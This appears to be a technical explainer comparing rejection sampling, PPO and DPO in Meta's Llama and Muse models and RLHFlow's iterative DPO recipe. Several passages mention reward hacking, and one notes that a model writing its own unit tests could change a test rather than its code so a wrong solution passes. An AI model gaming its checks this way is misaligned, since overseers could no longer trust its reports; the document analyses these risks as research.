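Through V3, Meta selected training answers only from those written by the preceding version, so V3 learned only from V2's answers. Scores kept improving, but when the researchers read the outputs, they noticed that V3 struggled more than earlier versions to write rhyming lines. In later rounds, they added the best answers from all earlier versions, including V1 and V2. Touvron and colleagues write that this improved performance considerably and solved the problem, but they give no figures.

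*Llama 2* describes the episode as forgetting and leaves its causes to further research. One likely contributor, which the paper mentions only in passing, is that each new version started again from the base model. RAFT instead keeps training the same model. If V3 began from the base model, it could acquire V2's abilities only through V2's selected answers. A skill that rarely appeared in those answers would be weaker in V3, even if V2 had it. Adding older answers brings back examples of such skills, but it also makes the training set larger and more varied. Without an ablation, we can't tell which change helped.

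An average reward can hide this kind of loss because poems are a small share of the prompts, and a reward model may give a poem with weak rhymes a good score for its content. Rejection sampling has no built-in safeguard against this, so Meta had to fix the problem by changing the training data.

### What PPO cost

For PPO, Meta used the safety reward model's score as the reward if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used the helpfulness reward model's score. The 0.15 threshold flagged 55% of all unsafe answers, and 89% of the answers it flagged were unsafe. Meta then rescaled the rewards to a common average and spread, which made training more stable and kept the rewards in proportion to the KL penalty.

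The penalty was light, with a coefficient β of 0.01 for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the larger ones. If training made every token of a 230-token answer 10% more likely than under the original policy, the log ratio for the whole answer would be about 22. At β = 0.005, the penalty would then be 0.11, or about a ninth of a standard deviation of the rescaled reward. Touvron and colleagues still found the penalty useful for stability and for limiting reward hacking.

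On the 70-billion-parameter model, a PPO iteration took about 330 seconds on average. A run of 200 to 400 iterations took between 18 and 37 hours and generated between 102,400 and 204,800 answers. With rejection sampling at K = 10, the same number of answers would cover only 10,240 to 20,480 prompts.

Generating the answers was initially the bottleneck. Meta split the model's weights across many GPUs to fit it in memory, and gathered them whenever a computation needed them. This works well for a training update, which passes through the network only once in each direction. Generating an answer takes one pass per token, so a 230-token answer needs 230 passes, and generation ran about 20 times slower. Meta solved this by assembling the full weights on each machine before generation and freeing the memory afterward.

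Rejection sampling avoids this difficulty because it generates and trains in separate stages. It also uses less memory, which is another practical reason to start with it. But PPO's computing time was small for a company of Meta's size. Touvron and colleagues do not give the number of GPUs. If it was 1,000, a 37-hour run would take 37,000 GPU-hours, about 2% of the 1.7 million Meta used to pretrain the same model.

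### The developers' explanations

Touvron and colleagues do not say directly why they used rejection sampling alone for so long. They recall in their discussion that many team members at first preferred supervised annotation, because a full written answer gives the model more information than a single judgment. Reinforcement learning had a reputation for instability and seemed obscure to many language researchers. Rejection sampling would have suited such a team, since it learns from human preferences but trains with the familiar SFT loss. This explanation is an inference from their account.

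The Llama 2 paper also says that reinforcement learning proved highly effective, especially given how little money and time it took. This supports PPO less than it seems to, because the paper counts rejection sampling as reinforcement learning too, and most versions of Llama 2-Chat used no other reinforcement learning algorithm.

Thomas Scialom, who led the post-training of Llama 2 and Llama 3, gave a later account in *llama 3*, a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He recalled that no company had published details on how many annotations to collect, which algorithm to use or how often to retrain, so the team had to work these out quickly. His first plan was to buy 100,000 more human-written answers and only a few comparisons. But within weeks, the model was usually writing better answers than the annotators.

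Scialom's explanation is that people vary in how well they write, and a model that imitates them learns their bad answers along with their good ones. Judging answers is easier than writing them. He said he is terrible at writing haiku but can say which of two he prefers. Comparisons can therefore teach a model to avoid the bad answers and even to write better than its annotators. When asked how much of the post-training improvement came from preference data and how much from human-written answers, he credited all of it to preference data.

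This is an argument for training on judgments, and it applies to rejection sampling as much as to PPO. Scialom's experience explains why Meta stopped at 27,540 demonstrations.

### Did PPO improve the model?

Touvron and colleagues tracked progress by comparing each version's answers with ChatGPT's on 584 prompts for helpfulness and 1,586 for safety. With Meta's own reward models as judges, Llama 2-Chat won more than half of the comparisons on both measures after V3. With GPT-4 as the judge, its lead was smaller, but the latest version still won more than 60%. Touvron and colleagues chart the results for individual versions but do not state in the text how much of the improvement came from PPO.

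Comparing successive versions does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because Meta also collected more comparisons and prompts and trained better reward models between versions, and after V3 it changed which answers it kept. The cleanest comparison within the project is between V5 before and after PPO, but it can show only whether PPO improves a model already trained with rejection sampling. Testing PPO against rejection sampling would require a second copy of the pre-PPO model, trained for another round on the highest-scoring answers from as many new samples as PPO used, with the same reward model.

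The results also depend on the judge. As in the RAFT experiments, a high score from the reward models that trained the policy is weak evidence that people would prefer its responses. PPO can exploit a reward model's flaws more thoroughly than a few rounds of best-of-K can, which would inflate PPO's scores more. GPT-4 is a more independent judge, but there were only 584 prompts. If one version wins about 60% of the time, another would have to differ from it by some 5 or 6 percentage points before the difference was clearly more than chance.

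To check for reward hacking, Meta asked three annotators to rate answers on a seven-point scale and found that the ratings rose with the reward-model scores. It also scored its models with a more general reward model, trained on public data, and saw no sign that the two reward models' scores were diverging. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the repeated updates may have helped prevent divergence. In ReST, which kept its reward model fixed, reward-model scores did drift away from human ratings. The contrast is only weak evidence for collecting new comparisons in every round, because the two projects differ in many other ways.

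The final human evaluation covered about 4,000 prompts, with three raters for each. The 70-billion-parameter model beat ChatGPT on 36% of them, tied on 31.5% and lost on 32.5%. The prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks, and raters agreed least when models were closely matched, as they were here. The result shows that the whole recipe produced a chatbot roughly as helpful as the ChatGPT of early 2023, but people rated only finished models, so the evaluation did not measure each stage's contribution.

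Touvron and colleagues tested the effect of safety data by training six models on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness examples, plus between none and all of about 100,000 safety examples. More safety data made answers to risky prompts much safer and left average helpfulness unchanged, although the models also refused more harmless requests. They ran no comparable controlled experiment on the training algorithm. A year later, Meta's recipe for Llama 3 kept rejection sampling but replaced PPO with DPO.

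## Llama 3: rejection sampling for the supervised data, DPO for preferences

In Llama 2-Chat, rejection sampling and PPO both trained the model to score well with a reward model. In Llama 3, a reward model still picks answers for supervised fine-tuning, but DPO then trains the model directly on pairs of answers that people have compared. Meta described the recipe in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (July 2024), which covers models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

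The case for using both is that supervised fine-tuning can teach a skill or format from examples, including ones the current model would rarely produce, while DPO makes some answers more likely relative to others. DPO also trains on the losing answer, which rejection sampling discards.

Supervised fine-tuning seems to set most of the model's abilities, with DPO making smaller adjustments. Code, reasoning and tool use make up 36% of the supervised examples but only 13% of the human comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning on short examples alone also badly damaged the model's ability to handle long texts, whereas DPO on short examples alone did no harm if the supervised model already handled long texts well. Meta suspects this is because DPO runs for fewer steps. However, Meta published no run with either stage left out, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

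### One round of the recipe

Meta repeated the following cycle six times.

| Stage | Training data | Judge of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | All human comparisons so far, without the close ones | People |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Best of 10 to 30 sampled answers per prompt, plus synthetic data and a little human-curated data | Reward model for the sampled answers; programs and other models for much of the rest |
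| DPO | Mainly the latest human comparisons, without the close ones | People |

Each round begins with new comparisons. As with Llama 2, annotators write prompts, compare two answers and rate the strength of their preference on a four-level scale, but Meta now trains only on pairs in the top two levels. For some prompts, annotators also improve the winning answer, which gives the reward model three answers in a known order: edited, chosen, rejected. Meta dropped the margin it had added to the reward-model loss for Llama 2 because it helped less as the data grew.

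Next, Meta sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each of the annotators' prompts, and the reward model selected the best. The answers usually came from the best model of the previous round, but sometimes from a specialist model. For coding prompts, Meta sampled from a "code expert", a copy of the model with extra pretraining on a trillion tokens, most of them code. In later rounds, Meta also added instructions about tone and format to the prompts before sampling.

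Sampling this many answers from a large model takes a lot of compute. Meta more than doubled the sampling speed with PagedAttention, which manages the memory a model uses while generating text. It lets all the answers to a prompt share one stored copy of the preceding conversation. An average supervised example has 536 tokens of earlier conversation and 310 of answer. Storing 20 such answers, each with its own copy of the conversation, takes memory for about 16,900 tokens, and sharing one copy cuts this to about 6,700.

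Meta mixes the selected answers with other data and fine-tunes the pretrained model on them for 8,500 to 9,000 steps. Each round starts again from the pretrained model, as in Llama 2, so gains from earlier rounds carry over only through the data. Meta does not give the overall share of rejection-sampled answers in the mix, but in the multilingual part it was 18.8%, well below the shares of translated reasoning problems and of data converted from other language tasks.

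DPO then trains the fine-tuned model on the latest preference pairs, with β = 0.1. The reward model can learn from old pairs because it has to judge many kinds of answer, but DPO works better on pairs that resemble the policy's current output. Even the latest pairs come from the best models of earlier rounds, not from the model that DPO is training.

Finally, Meta averages the weights of models trained on different versions of the data or with different settings. It does this for the reward model, the supervised model and the DPO model. The best models then supply answers for the next set of comparisons.

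Lambert's slides for the RLHF Book describe this as a recipe with no online reinforcement learning, in which the reward model only filters. This limits the damage from a faulty reward model, which can let a bad answer into the supervised data but can't keep pushing the policy toward a higher score through a training loop. Biases in the human judgments are harder to contain. If annotators favor long answers too much, both the reward model and DPO will learn that bias from the same comparisons.

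### Meta's reasons for preferring DPO to PPO

Meta made this choice partly for simplicity. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists "managing complexity" as one of three priorities for the whole project and describes reinforcement learning algorithms as less stable and harder to scale. The other reason is that Meta tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval.

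The claim that DPO needs less compute than PPO is plausible. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the 405-billion-parameter model takes up 810 gigabytes. DPO's two models need about 1.6 terabytes for their weights, and PPO's four need twice that if all are the same size. PPO also has to generate new answers throughout training. The saving applies only to the preference stage, because Meta still generated 10 to 30 answers per prompt to build the supervised data.

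Meta published no figures to support its claim that DPO performed better than PPO. The finished models scored 80.4, 87.5 and 88.6 on IFEval, from smallest to largest, but Meta gives no scores for versions trained with PPO. It also doesn't say how large the PPO runs were, how carefully it tuned them or which reward model they used. The claim is one well-funded team's conclusion from its own trials, and isn't evidence that DPO is generally better. The effect of the algorithm also can't be separated from that of the data, because PPO used a reward model's scores while DPO used human choices.

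DPO may also do better on IFEval because the benchmark tests only explicit constraints. A reward model that scores an answer as a whole may not reliably reflect whether the answer has exactly three paragraphs. PPO would then be optimizing a score that barely depends on the constraint. Meta offers no explanation.

### Did Llama 3 use PPO?

Descriptions of Llama 3's post-training disagree because Meta released two sets of models. The first 8- and 70-billion-parameter chat models came out in April 2024. In its launch post, Meta (2024) described their post-training as a combination of supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO and DPO. Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* and Lambert's newsletter *Interconnects* repeated this list, and many later summaries of "Llama 3" derive from it.

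The July paper describes PPO only as something Meta explored. It uses the name Llama 3 throughout, but all its results are for Llama 3.1, the models released that month, so it is compatible with the April post. According to Meta, the April models used PPO and DPO, while the July models used DPO without PPO. Meta has not explained whether it dropped PPO between the releases or whether the April post counted experiments that had little influence on the final models.

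The April post credits "PPO and DPO" together with large gains in reasoning and coding, so it gives no evidence about either one alone. Meta's explanation is that a model faced with a hard question sometimes produces the right reasoning but cannot select it, and that training on preference rankings teaches it to. This explanation is not specific to PPO or DPO, since rejection sampling also finds the occasional good answer and makes it more likely.

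### How DPO can make good answers less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it can fall even as both become less likely. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen answer by 10 and that of the rejected one by 30. With β = 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 2.0 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, yet the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen answer. Spread over 284 tokens, the average answer length in Meta's comparisons, that drop makes each token only 3 or 4% less likely. But the lost probability shifts to other answers, which may be ones that nobody has judged.

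Researchers call this likelihood displacement or probability displacement. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average log-probability of both chosen and rejected answers also fell on a held-out test set.

One explanation comes from the usual order of training. In many DPO experiments, researchers first fine-tune the model on the chosen answers and then use the result as the reference π₀. *From r to Q* (2024) shows what follows if this first step works perfectly, so that the reference writes answers with the same probabilities as the chosen data. For any new policy π,

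average of β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) over chosen answers = −β KL(π₀ ‖ π)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the right-hand side can't be positive. The reference already fits the chosen answers as well as any model can, so any change makes them less likely on average. In experiments with this supervised step, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers both declined while the margin between them grew. Without the step, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and the reward of the chosen answers stayed above zero.

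The argument applies only loosely to Llama 3, because Meta's supervised data combines answers selected by the reward model with other material, rather than using the winners of the DPO pairs. But the two sets share many prompts, and closely related models wrote the answers. The probability of chosen answers can therefore be expected to fall somewhat even when nothing has gone wrong.

### Masked tokens and an added SFT term

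Meta changed DPO in two ways to keep it stable. First, it removed formatting tokens, the special markers that open a message and end an answer, from the DPO loss. These tokens appear in both the chosen and the rejected answer, so DPO pushes the probability of the same token both up and down. Meta had seen models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly, and suspected that this conflict was the cause.

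The second change adds the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen answer:

total loss = DPO loss + 0.2 × SFT loss on the chosen answer

Papers usually call the added part a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) interprets it as a constraint: DPO widens the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, while the NLL term keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling. Meta wanted the term to preserve formatting as well as this probability. NVIDIA used a similar term for its Nemotron models.

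The effect of the 0.2 weight depends on whether the SFT loss sums or averages over tokens, which Meta does not specify. In the example above, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10. If the loss is a sum, the extra term rises by 2.0, more than the 0.57 drop in the DPO loss, so the change increases the total loss. If it is an average over 284 tokens, the extra term rises by only 0.007, and the total loss still falls by almost 0.57.

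The balance between the two terms also shifts during training. The DPO loss pushes up the log-probability of the chosen answer with a strength of 0.05 when the margin is zero, but only 0.012 when the margin is 2.0. The SFT term's strength stays constant, at 0.2 if it sums over the tokens and about 0.0007 if it averages them. The summed version is stronger than the DPO term from the start, while the averaged version overtakes it only at a margin of about 5. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) criticizes the fixed weight because, as the SFT term takes over, the model can drift away from the reference and overfit to the chosen answers.

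The evidence on whether the term helps is mixed. Meta modeled it on *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024), in which a model writes several solutions to each problem and trains on pairs of correct and incorrect ones in repeated rounds. With the term added, this method greatly improved results on mathematics and science questions. But *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that the term made results worse in an experiment that also used repeated rounds on mathematics problems. The model's performance peaked in the second round and then declined. The rejected answers became more likely along with the chosen ones, and the paper attributes the decline to a collapse in the variety of the model's output.

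A broader test suggests that keeping the chosen answer likely is the wrong goal in itself. In *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained models with 7 and 35 billion parameters using DPO and two related methods. They then used a separate reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots. The best models gave the chosen answers a middling probability. Models that gave them a higher probability tended to recall facts better, while those that gave them a slightly lower one tended to produce more varied answers and win more comparisons. Adding the SFT term to DPO, at four weights, made a difference only in runs where it changed the probability of the chosen answers.

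They suggest adjusting the weight during training instead of fixing it as Meta did. One warning sign they propose is how widely probability is spread over the ten most likely next tokens. In DPO runs, the spread first widened and later narrowed, and performance often began to fall at about the time it narrowed. A developer could strengthen the SFT term at that point or stop training.

Meta's term is probably best understood as a safeguard against the severe cases, in which the model loses its formatting or shifts to answers outside the data. Meta reports that the term made training more stable, but gives no scores with and without it. Researchers were still working on the underlying problem in 2026, when *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* examined which variants of the loss avoid it.

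### Where sampling stopped helping

Most of the supervised data came from models, and in the early rounds it contained too many emoji and exclamation points, much like the data that the first RAFT reward model had scored highly. Meta wrote rules to remove or edit such answers and limited the share of examples with stock phrases such as "I apologize."

The more serious limit appeared in programming, where training the 405-billion-parameter model on its own generated data did not help and sometimes made it worse. The 8- and 70-billion-parameter models improved a lot when Meta trained them on data from a larger model, but the 405-billion-parameter model had no larger model to learn from. If nobody checks the answers, training a model on its own output mostly teaches it to repeat what it already does, including its mistakes.

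Meta solved this by running the code. The model wrote a solution to a programming problem, and Meta put it through a parser and a linter, programs that detect syntax errors and suspicious code. The model also wrote unit tests, short programs that check whether a solution gives the expected results. When a solution failed, the model received the error messages and tried again. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but passed after correction. Meta added only the conversations that passed every check, about a million, to the supervised data.

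These checks are useful because they add information the model did not have when it wrote the answer. But Meta says they only approximate correctness. The model wrote its own tests and could respond to a failure by changing the test instead of the code, so a wrong solution could pass a wrong test.

A large model can still learn from its own samples. Rejection sampling also trains a model on its own answers, but a reward model trained on human comparisons supplies outside information. Meta continued to use rejection sampling for general conversation with the 405-billion-parameter model. For code, a reward model is a weaker check than running the program, because a subtle bug may not be visible in the text.

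Many rejection-sampled answers about code mix explanation with code fragments that can't be run, so Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade them, with one point for correctness and one for style. Benchmark scores fell when Meta kept only answers with both points, because the filter removed mostly answers to hard prompts, which were the most likely to contain a flaw.

Suppose, for example, that half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and that 90% of answers to easy prompts get full marks but only 10% of answers to hard ones do. If only answers with full marks are kept, hard prompts make up just 10% of the data, so the model gets little training on the problems it most needs to learn. Taking the best of K answers to each prompt avoids this because every prompt keeps one answer, though the best answer to a hard prompt may still be wrong. Meta kept its strict standard but revised the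 answers to the hardest prompts until they met it, which restored performance.

Meta also found that its two quality scores often disagreed. One came from the reward model, and Meta counted the top quarter of examples as high quality. The other came from Llama 3 itself, which graded general English answers for accuracy, instruction following and tone, and Meta counted only those with the maximum score as high quality. Some disagreement is unavoidable when two tests accept different shares of the data. If Llama 3 gave half the examples full marks, for instance, the two scores would disagree on at least a quarter of all examples. But accepting an example if it passed either test gave the best recall on an internal test, meaning the fewest good examples were missed, so each score was excluding some good answers that the other included.

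For languages other than English, the reward model was also not enough to filter the samples, so before using it to choose among them, Meta checked that each answer was in the language and script of the prompt. Higher temperatures made the answers more creative but also made the model switch languages unnaturally. Meta picked temperatures at random between 0.2 and 1 in early rounds and used 0.6 in the last round. That is half the temperature that Meta had found best for getting the highest reward from a set of samples with a late version of Llama 2-Chat.

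### Llama 4 and later models

Within a year, Meta reversed its position on reinforcement learning. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) describes light supervised fine-tuning, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO. In online reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes during training, as in PPO, although Meta does not name the algorithm. Meta had found that supervised fine-tuning and DPO could "over-constrain" the model, which limited its exploration during reinforcement learning and lowered its accuracy, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics.

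Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good solution only if the model sometimes writes one. If earlier training has made the model give nearly the same answer each time it attempts a given problem, as it may for almost every problem, there will be little to choose between its samples. Later versions of Llama 2-Chat had lost variety in this way on factual prompts.

Meta therefore had Llama models label the supervised data by difficulty and removed more than half of it as too easy. For Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, with nearly two trillion parameters, it removed 95%. In Llama 3, the strict code filter had accidentally done the opposite by removing the hard prompts.

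During reinforcement learning, Meta continually filtered prompts to keep only medium and hard ones. For Behemoth, it also dropped prompts with zero advantage. If a model solves a problem in every attempt or in none, all the attempts get the same reward, so none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from them under a method like GRPO. Removing such prompts concentrates computation on problems the model sometimes solves.

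DPO came last and had a smaller role. Meta used it to handle "corner cases" in response quality and to balance the model's reasoning with its conversational ability. The post does not mention rejection sampling, though Meta may have used it to produce some of the supervised data.

Meta describes the result of reinforcement learning as a step change but does not compare it with the Llama 3 recipe on the same base model. Llama 4 also had a new architecture and more than twice as much pretraining data, and its Maverick model was trained on the outputs of Behemoth, so outsiders cannot measure the effect of the new recipe. The change suggests that Meta's developers came to believe it was better, presumably based on internal results.

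It also casts doubt on how general Meta's 2024 objections to PPO were. One objection was that reinforcement learning is hard to scale, and Meta built a new training system for Llama 4 to address this. Instead of keeping all the models in memory together, as the earlier system did, it placed them on separate GPUs and ran them asynchronously, which Meta credits with making training about ten times as efficient. Meta's goals had also changed. In 2024 it emphasized DPO's advantage in instruction following, while in 2025 it wanted better results in mathematics and code, where a program can often check the answer, leaving no learned reward model for the policy to exploit.

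Meta's newer models rely on reinforcement learning even more openly. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) presents it as the main stage after pretraining. It acknowledges that large-scale reinforcement learning tends to be unstable, as Meta had complained in 2024, but reports smooth and predictable gains from a rebuilt system. The training rewards correct answers and penalizes long thinking. As training went on, the model solved more problems on a single attempt, and it also solved more problems at least once in 16 attempts. Meta takes this as a sign that the model became more reliable without losing variety in its reasoning, a loss it had seen as a danger of heavy supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

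For Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, Meta combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, according to the description reprinted by IT-Online. In on-policy distillation, a small model writes its own answers and is trained to match a larger model's predictions for each token. Llama 2's smaller models were instead trained on answers that the largest model had written. The model card, Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, also lists separate supervised and reinforcement learning stages for safety. Neither description mentions rejection sampling or DPO, but both are far less detailed than the Llama 3 paper, so Meta may still have used either method.

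## RLHFlow: training on the best and the worst answer

Best-of-n fine-tuning generates n answers and trains only on the best. The reward model's scores also identify the worst answer, which shows a mistake the current model makes. Fine-tuning on the best answer lowers the probability of the worst only as a side effect, while DPO lowers it directly. Llama 3's DPO stage already used losing answers, but Meta paid people to pick them out.

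In *RLHF Workflow*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) described an open recipe that uses a reward model to pick both the best and the worst answer for training. Three of them, Hanze Dong, Wei Xiong and Tong Zhang, had also co-written the RAFT paper a year earlier. The group, from Salesforce and the University of Illinois, releases its code and models under the name RLHFlow.

Pairing the best and worst answers also gives more reliable labels. In the earlier example, a person would prefer A to D 95% of the time, but A to B only 73% of the time. If the scores are roughly right, A and D are much less likely to be in the wrong order than A and B.

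### Why iterative DPO?

*RLHF Workflow* objects to PPO on practical grounds. PPO needs more memory, and getting good results from it takes a long search over settings and implementation details, with each trial on a language model using a lot of compute. The group's model card, *LLaMA3-iterative-DPO-final*, says the DPO-based recipe needs much less compute and is simpler to tune. The group did not run PPO, so these objections explain its choice but don't show that PPO would have done worse.

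Offline DPO avoids these problems by training on a fixed file of pairs, usually written by other models. Dong and colleagues object that no such file can cover everything the policy may come to write. As training proceeds, the policy's answers grow less like those in the file, which contains no judgments of the new ones. They cite a PPO run at Anthropic in which the trained model became, on average, more than e²⁵ (72 billion) times as likely as the original to write its answers. For a 250-token answer, that is only about 10% per token, but it makes the trained model's typical answers extremely rare in samples from the original.

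In iterative DPO, the updated model writes new answers, a judge compares them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. Meta used human judges for Llama 2, but an open project could not afford that, so Dong and colleagues used a reward model. This reward model also learned from a fixed dataset, but they conjecture that it still helps because a model that judges answers generalizes better to new ones than a model that writes them.

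### One round of the recipe

Dong and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3-8B for one pass over public instruction data. They built their reward model from Meta's chat version of Llama-3-8B and trained it on about 850,000 comparisons from ten public datasets. People judged about a third of the comparisons, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 judged the rest.

They also trained a pairwise model, which takes two answers and predicts which is better. It was more accurate than the ordinary reward model on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test for reward models (94.7% against 86.4%). They still used the ordinary reward model, because comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 comparisons instead of eight scores, and a length penalty is easier to apply to a score than to a comparison.

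Each of the three rounds uses 20,000 prompts. The current policy (the SFT model in the first round) generates half of its answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. The reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair unless they are identical. DPO then trains on the pairs for two passes with β = 0.1.

The DPO loss uses the original SFT model as its reference in every round, so it always measures how far the policy has moved from that model in total. If each round used the previous round's model instead, nothing would pull the policy back toward the original, and small movements could add up.

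The weights, by contrast, carry over from one round to the next. Meta restarted from the pretrained model each time. Restarting here and training on all the pairs collected so far would take 20,000 pairs, then 40,000, then 60,000, or 120,000 in total. Continuing with only the new pairs takes 60,000 in total, consistent with the reported halving of training time. Dong and colleagues saw no loss of quality.

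The paper is inconsistent about how many answers the policy generates per prompt. It describes the pair as the best and worst of 8, but also says that each round generated 20,000 × 16 answers. Eight answers at each of the two temperatures would make 16, but the algorithm as written divides n between the temperatures, so n would be 16, not 8. The sample commands in RLHFlow's *Online RLHF* don't resolve this. They generate 4 answers at temperature 1.0 and select the pair with the highest and lowest reward, but they are probably illustrations rather than a record of the experiment, since they start from Meta's chat model and use a lower learning rate than the paper.

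Sampling 16 answers per prompt instead of 8 doubles the number generated over three rounds, from 480,000 to 960,000. If scores follow a bell curve, the average gap between the best and worst answers in a pair grows only from 2.8 to 3.5 standard deviations.

### The exploration argument

*RLHF Workflow* also gives a theoretical reason for pairing very different answers. A comparison adds little information if its result is already predictable from the data. A model trained only on comparisons between slight variations of the answer it already favors may never learn that another kind of answer is better.

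The theory therefore uses two policies, a main policy and an enhancer. The main policy is the best one that the data so far supports. The enhancer generates answers that differ from the main policy's in ways the data covers poorly, but it stays close enough to the main policy that its answers remain sensible. Comparing answers from the two policies fills those gaps.

This idealized version has a mathematical guarantee. If the reward is a weighted sum of d features of an answer, the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to d, and the number of comparisons per round grows with d/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the error therefore requires about four times as many comparisons per round but hardly any more rounds.

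Computing the enhancer requires a measure of how uncertain each comparison remains given the data, and no usable formula for this exists outside the linear case. Dong and colleagues instead follow a rule of thumb, which is to make the two policies as different as possible while keeping both near the current model. The best and worst of n samples fit this rule because the current model generates both and the KL bound for best-of-n limits how far either choice can move from that model.

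This substitution weakens the argument, because the theory assumes that every new comparison brings information from an outside judge about what people prefer. The recipe instead uses the same fixed reward model to select the two answers and rank them. New samples let the policy learn how that reward model scores the answers the policy has begun to write, but they can't correct the reward model's errors, as Meta's new human comparisons for Llama 2 could.

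### Results

AlpacaEval 2 scores here are the length-controlled ones.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.2 | 7.69 | 5.6 |
| Offline DPO | 22.5 | 8.17 | 22.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 31.3 | 8.46 | 29.1 |
| Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 8.16 | 20.6 |
| Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 8.95 | 41.1 |

Offline DPO roughly matched Meta's chat model of the same size, and iterative DPO clearly beat it without any new human judgments. Iteration made little difference on academic tests.

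| Test | SFT | Offline DPO | Iterative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 53.4 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| ARC (science questions) | 61.4 | 65.2 | 64.3 |

Iterative DPO scored higher than offline DPO on four of these tests and lower on two, with no difference larger than 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues believe that the model gets its abilities from pretraining and SFT, and that DPO helps the model use them.

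The gains from iteration were therefore almost entirely on the three chat benchmarks, where GPT-4 is the judge. GPT models had also made most of the judgments behind the reward model, so the policy may partly have learned GPT-4's preferences. Dong and colleagues read some of the answers and found that the iterative model wrote in more detail, with more lists and bold text, which they consider a key reason for its higher win rate. When asked what gremolata is, for example, the offline model wrote one paragraph, while the iterative model listed the ingredients, described each one and gave proportions. A reader might well prefer the second answer, but the two differ mostly in presentation.

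The scores also depend on how GPT-4 grades the answers. With another AlpacaEval configuration, the same model scored 37.2 instead of 31.3, a difference of 5.9 points. For comparison, iteration had added 8.8 points. The model card lists the higher figure. Dong and colleagues could raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8 and the Arena-Hard score to 35.7, but scores on academic benchmarks then dropped significantly. They chose which version to report by having people evaluate answers to randomly chosen prompts.

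### Length and the choice of reward model

The iterative model's answers were much longer than the SFT model's. To counter this, Dong and colleagues trained another version in which they adjusted the scores before choosing the pairs:

adjusted score = r(x, y) − 0.001 × (number of characters in y)

Under this rule, A (score 2.0) loses first place to B (score 1.0) if A is more than 1,000 characters longer. A third version used UltraRM-13B, a public reward model, without a penalty.

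| Scores used to choose pairs | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow's reward model | 31.3 | 29.1 | 656 | 80.7 | 64.6 |
| Same, with length penalty | 38.1 | 22.1 | 382 | 78.8 | 66.5 |
| UltraRM-13B | 20.7 | 24.3 | 745 | 78.9 | 63.7 |

The penalty shortened answers by 42%. It raised the AlpacaEval 2 score, which corrected for length, and lowered the Arena-Hard score, which did not. Dong and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard needs a length correction too. With the penalty, the iterative model did no better on Arena-Hard than offline DPO, which scored 22.4. The paper does not report the length of the offline model's answers, so it is unclear how much of the iterative model's 6.7-point lead on that test without the penalty came from length.

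Choosing the best and worst answers amplifies a small reward-model bias toward longer answers. The correlation between score and length was only 0.06 for RLHFlow's reward model and 0.19 for UltraRM-13B. If scores and lengths are normally distributed, the best of 8 answers is on average 0.17 standard deviations longer than the worst under RLHFlow's model and 0.54 longer under UltraRM-13B. This is twice the length difference that imitating the best answer would introduce, because the best answer differs half as much from an average one, and DPO trains directly on the contrast between best and worst.

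With UltraRM-13B as the reward model, three rounds of iterative DPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 than offline DPO, so iteration can't make up for a poor reward model. The resulting model also scored slightly lower on five of the six academic tests than the one trained with RLHFlow's reward model, which Dong and colleagues attribute partly to UltraRM-13B's weakness at reasoning. UltraRM-13B may, for instance, give high scores to code with many comments that look helpful but are useless. Training loss was still lower with UltraRM-13B, perhaps because its preferences were simpler to learn, so a low DPO loss doesn't show that the preference pairs are good.

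### What the comparison leaves out

The offline and iterative DPO models differed in more than the number of rounds. The offline model trained for one pass on Nectar, a public preference dataset, while the iterative model trained for two passes on pairs from its own samples. The prompts, the models that wrote the answers and the judge also differed. A cleaner baseline would sample answers to all 60,000 prompts from the SFT model at once, build the pairs with the same reward model and train for equally long.

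The experiment also has no model trained on the best answers alone, which would have needed no extra sampling because the answers and scores already existed. Without one, the results are evidence that iteration helps, but they don't isolate its effect or show whether training on the worst answer helped.

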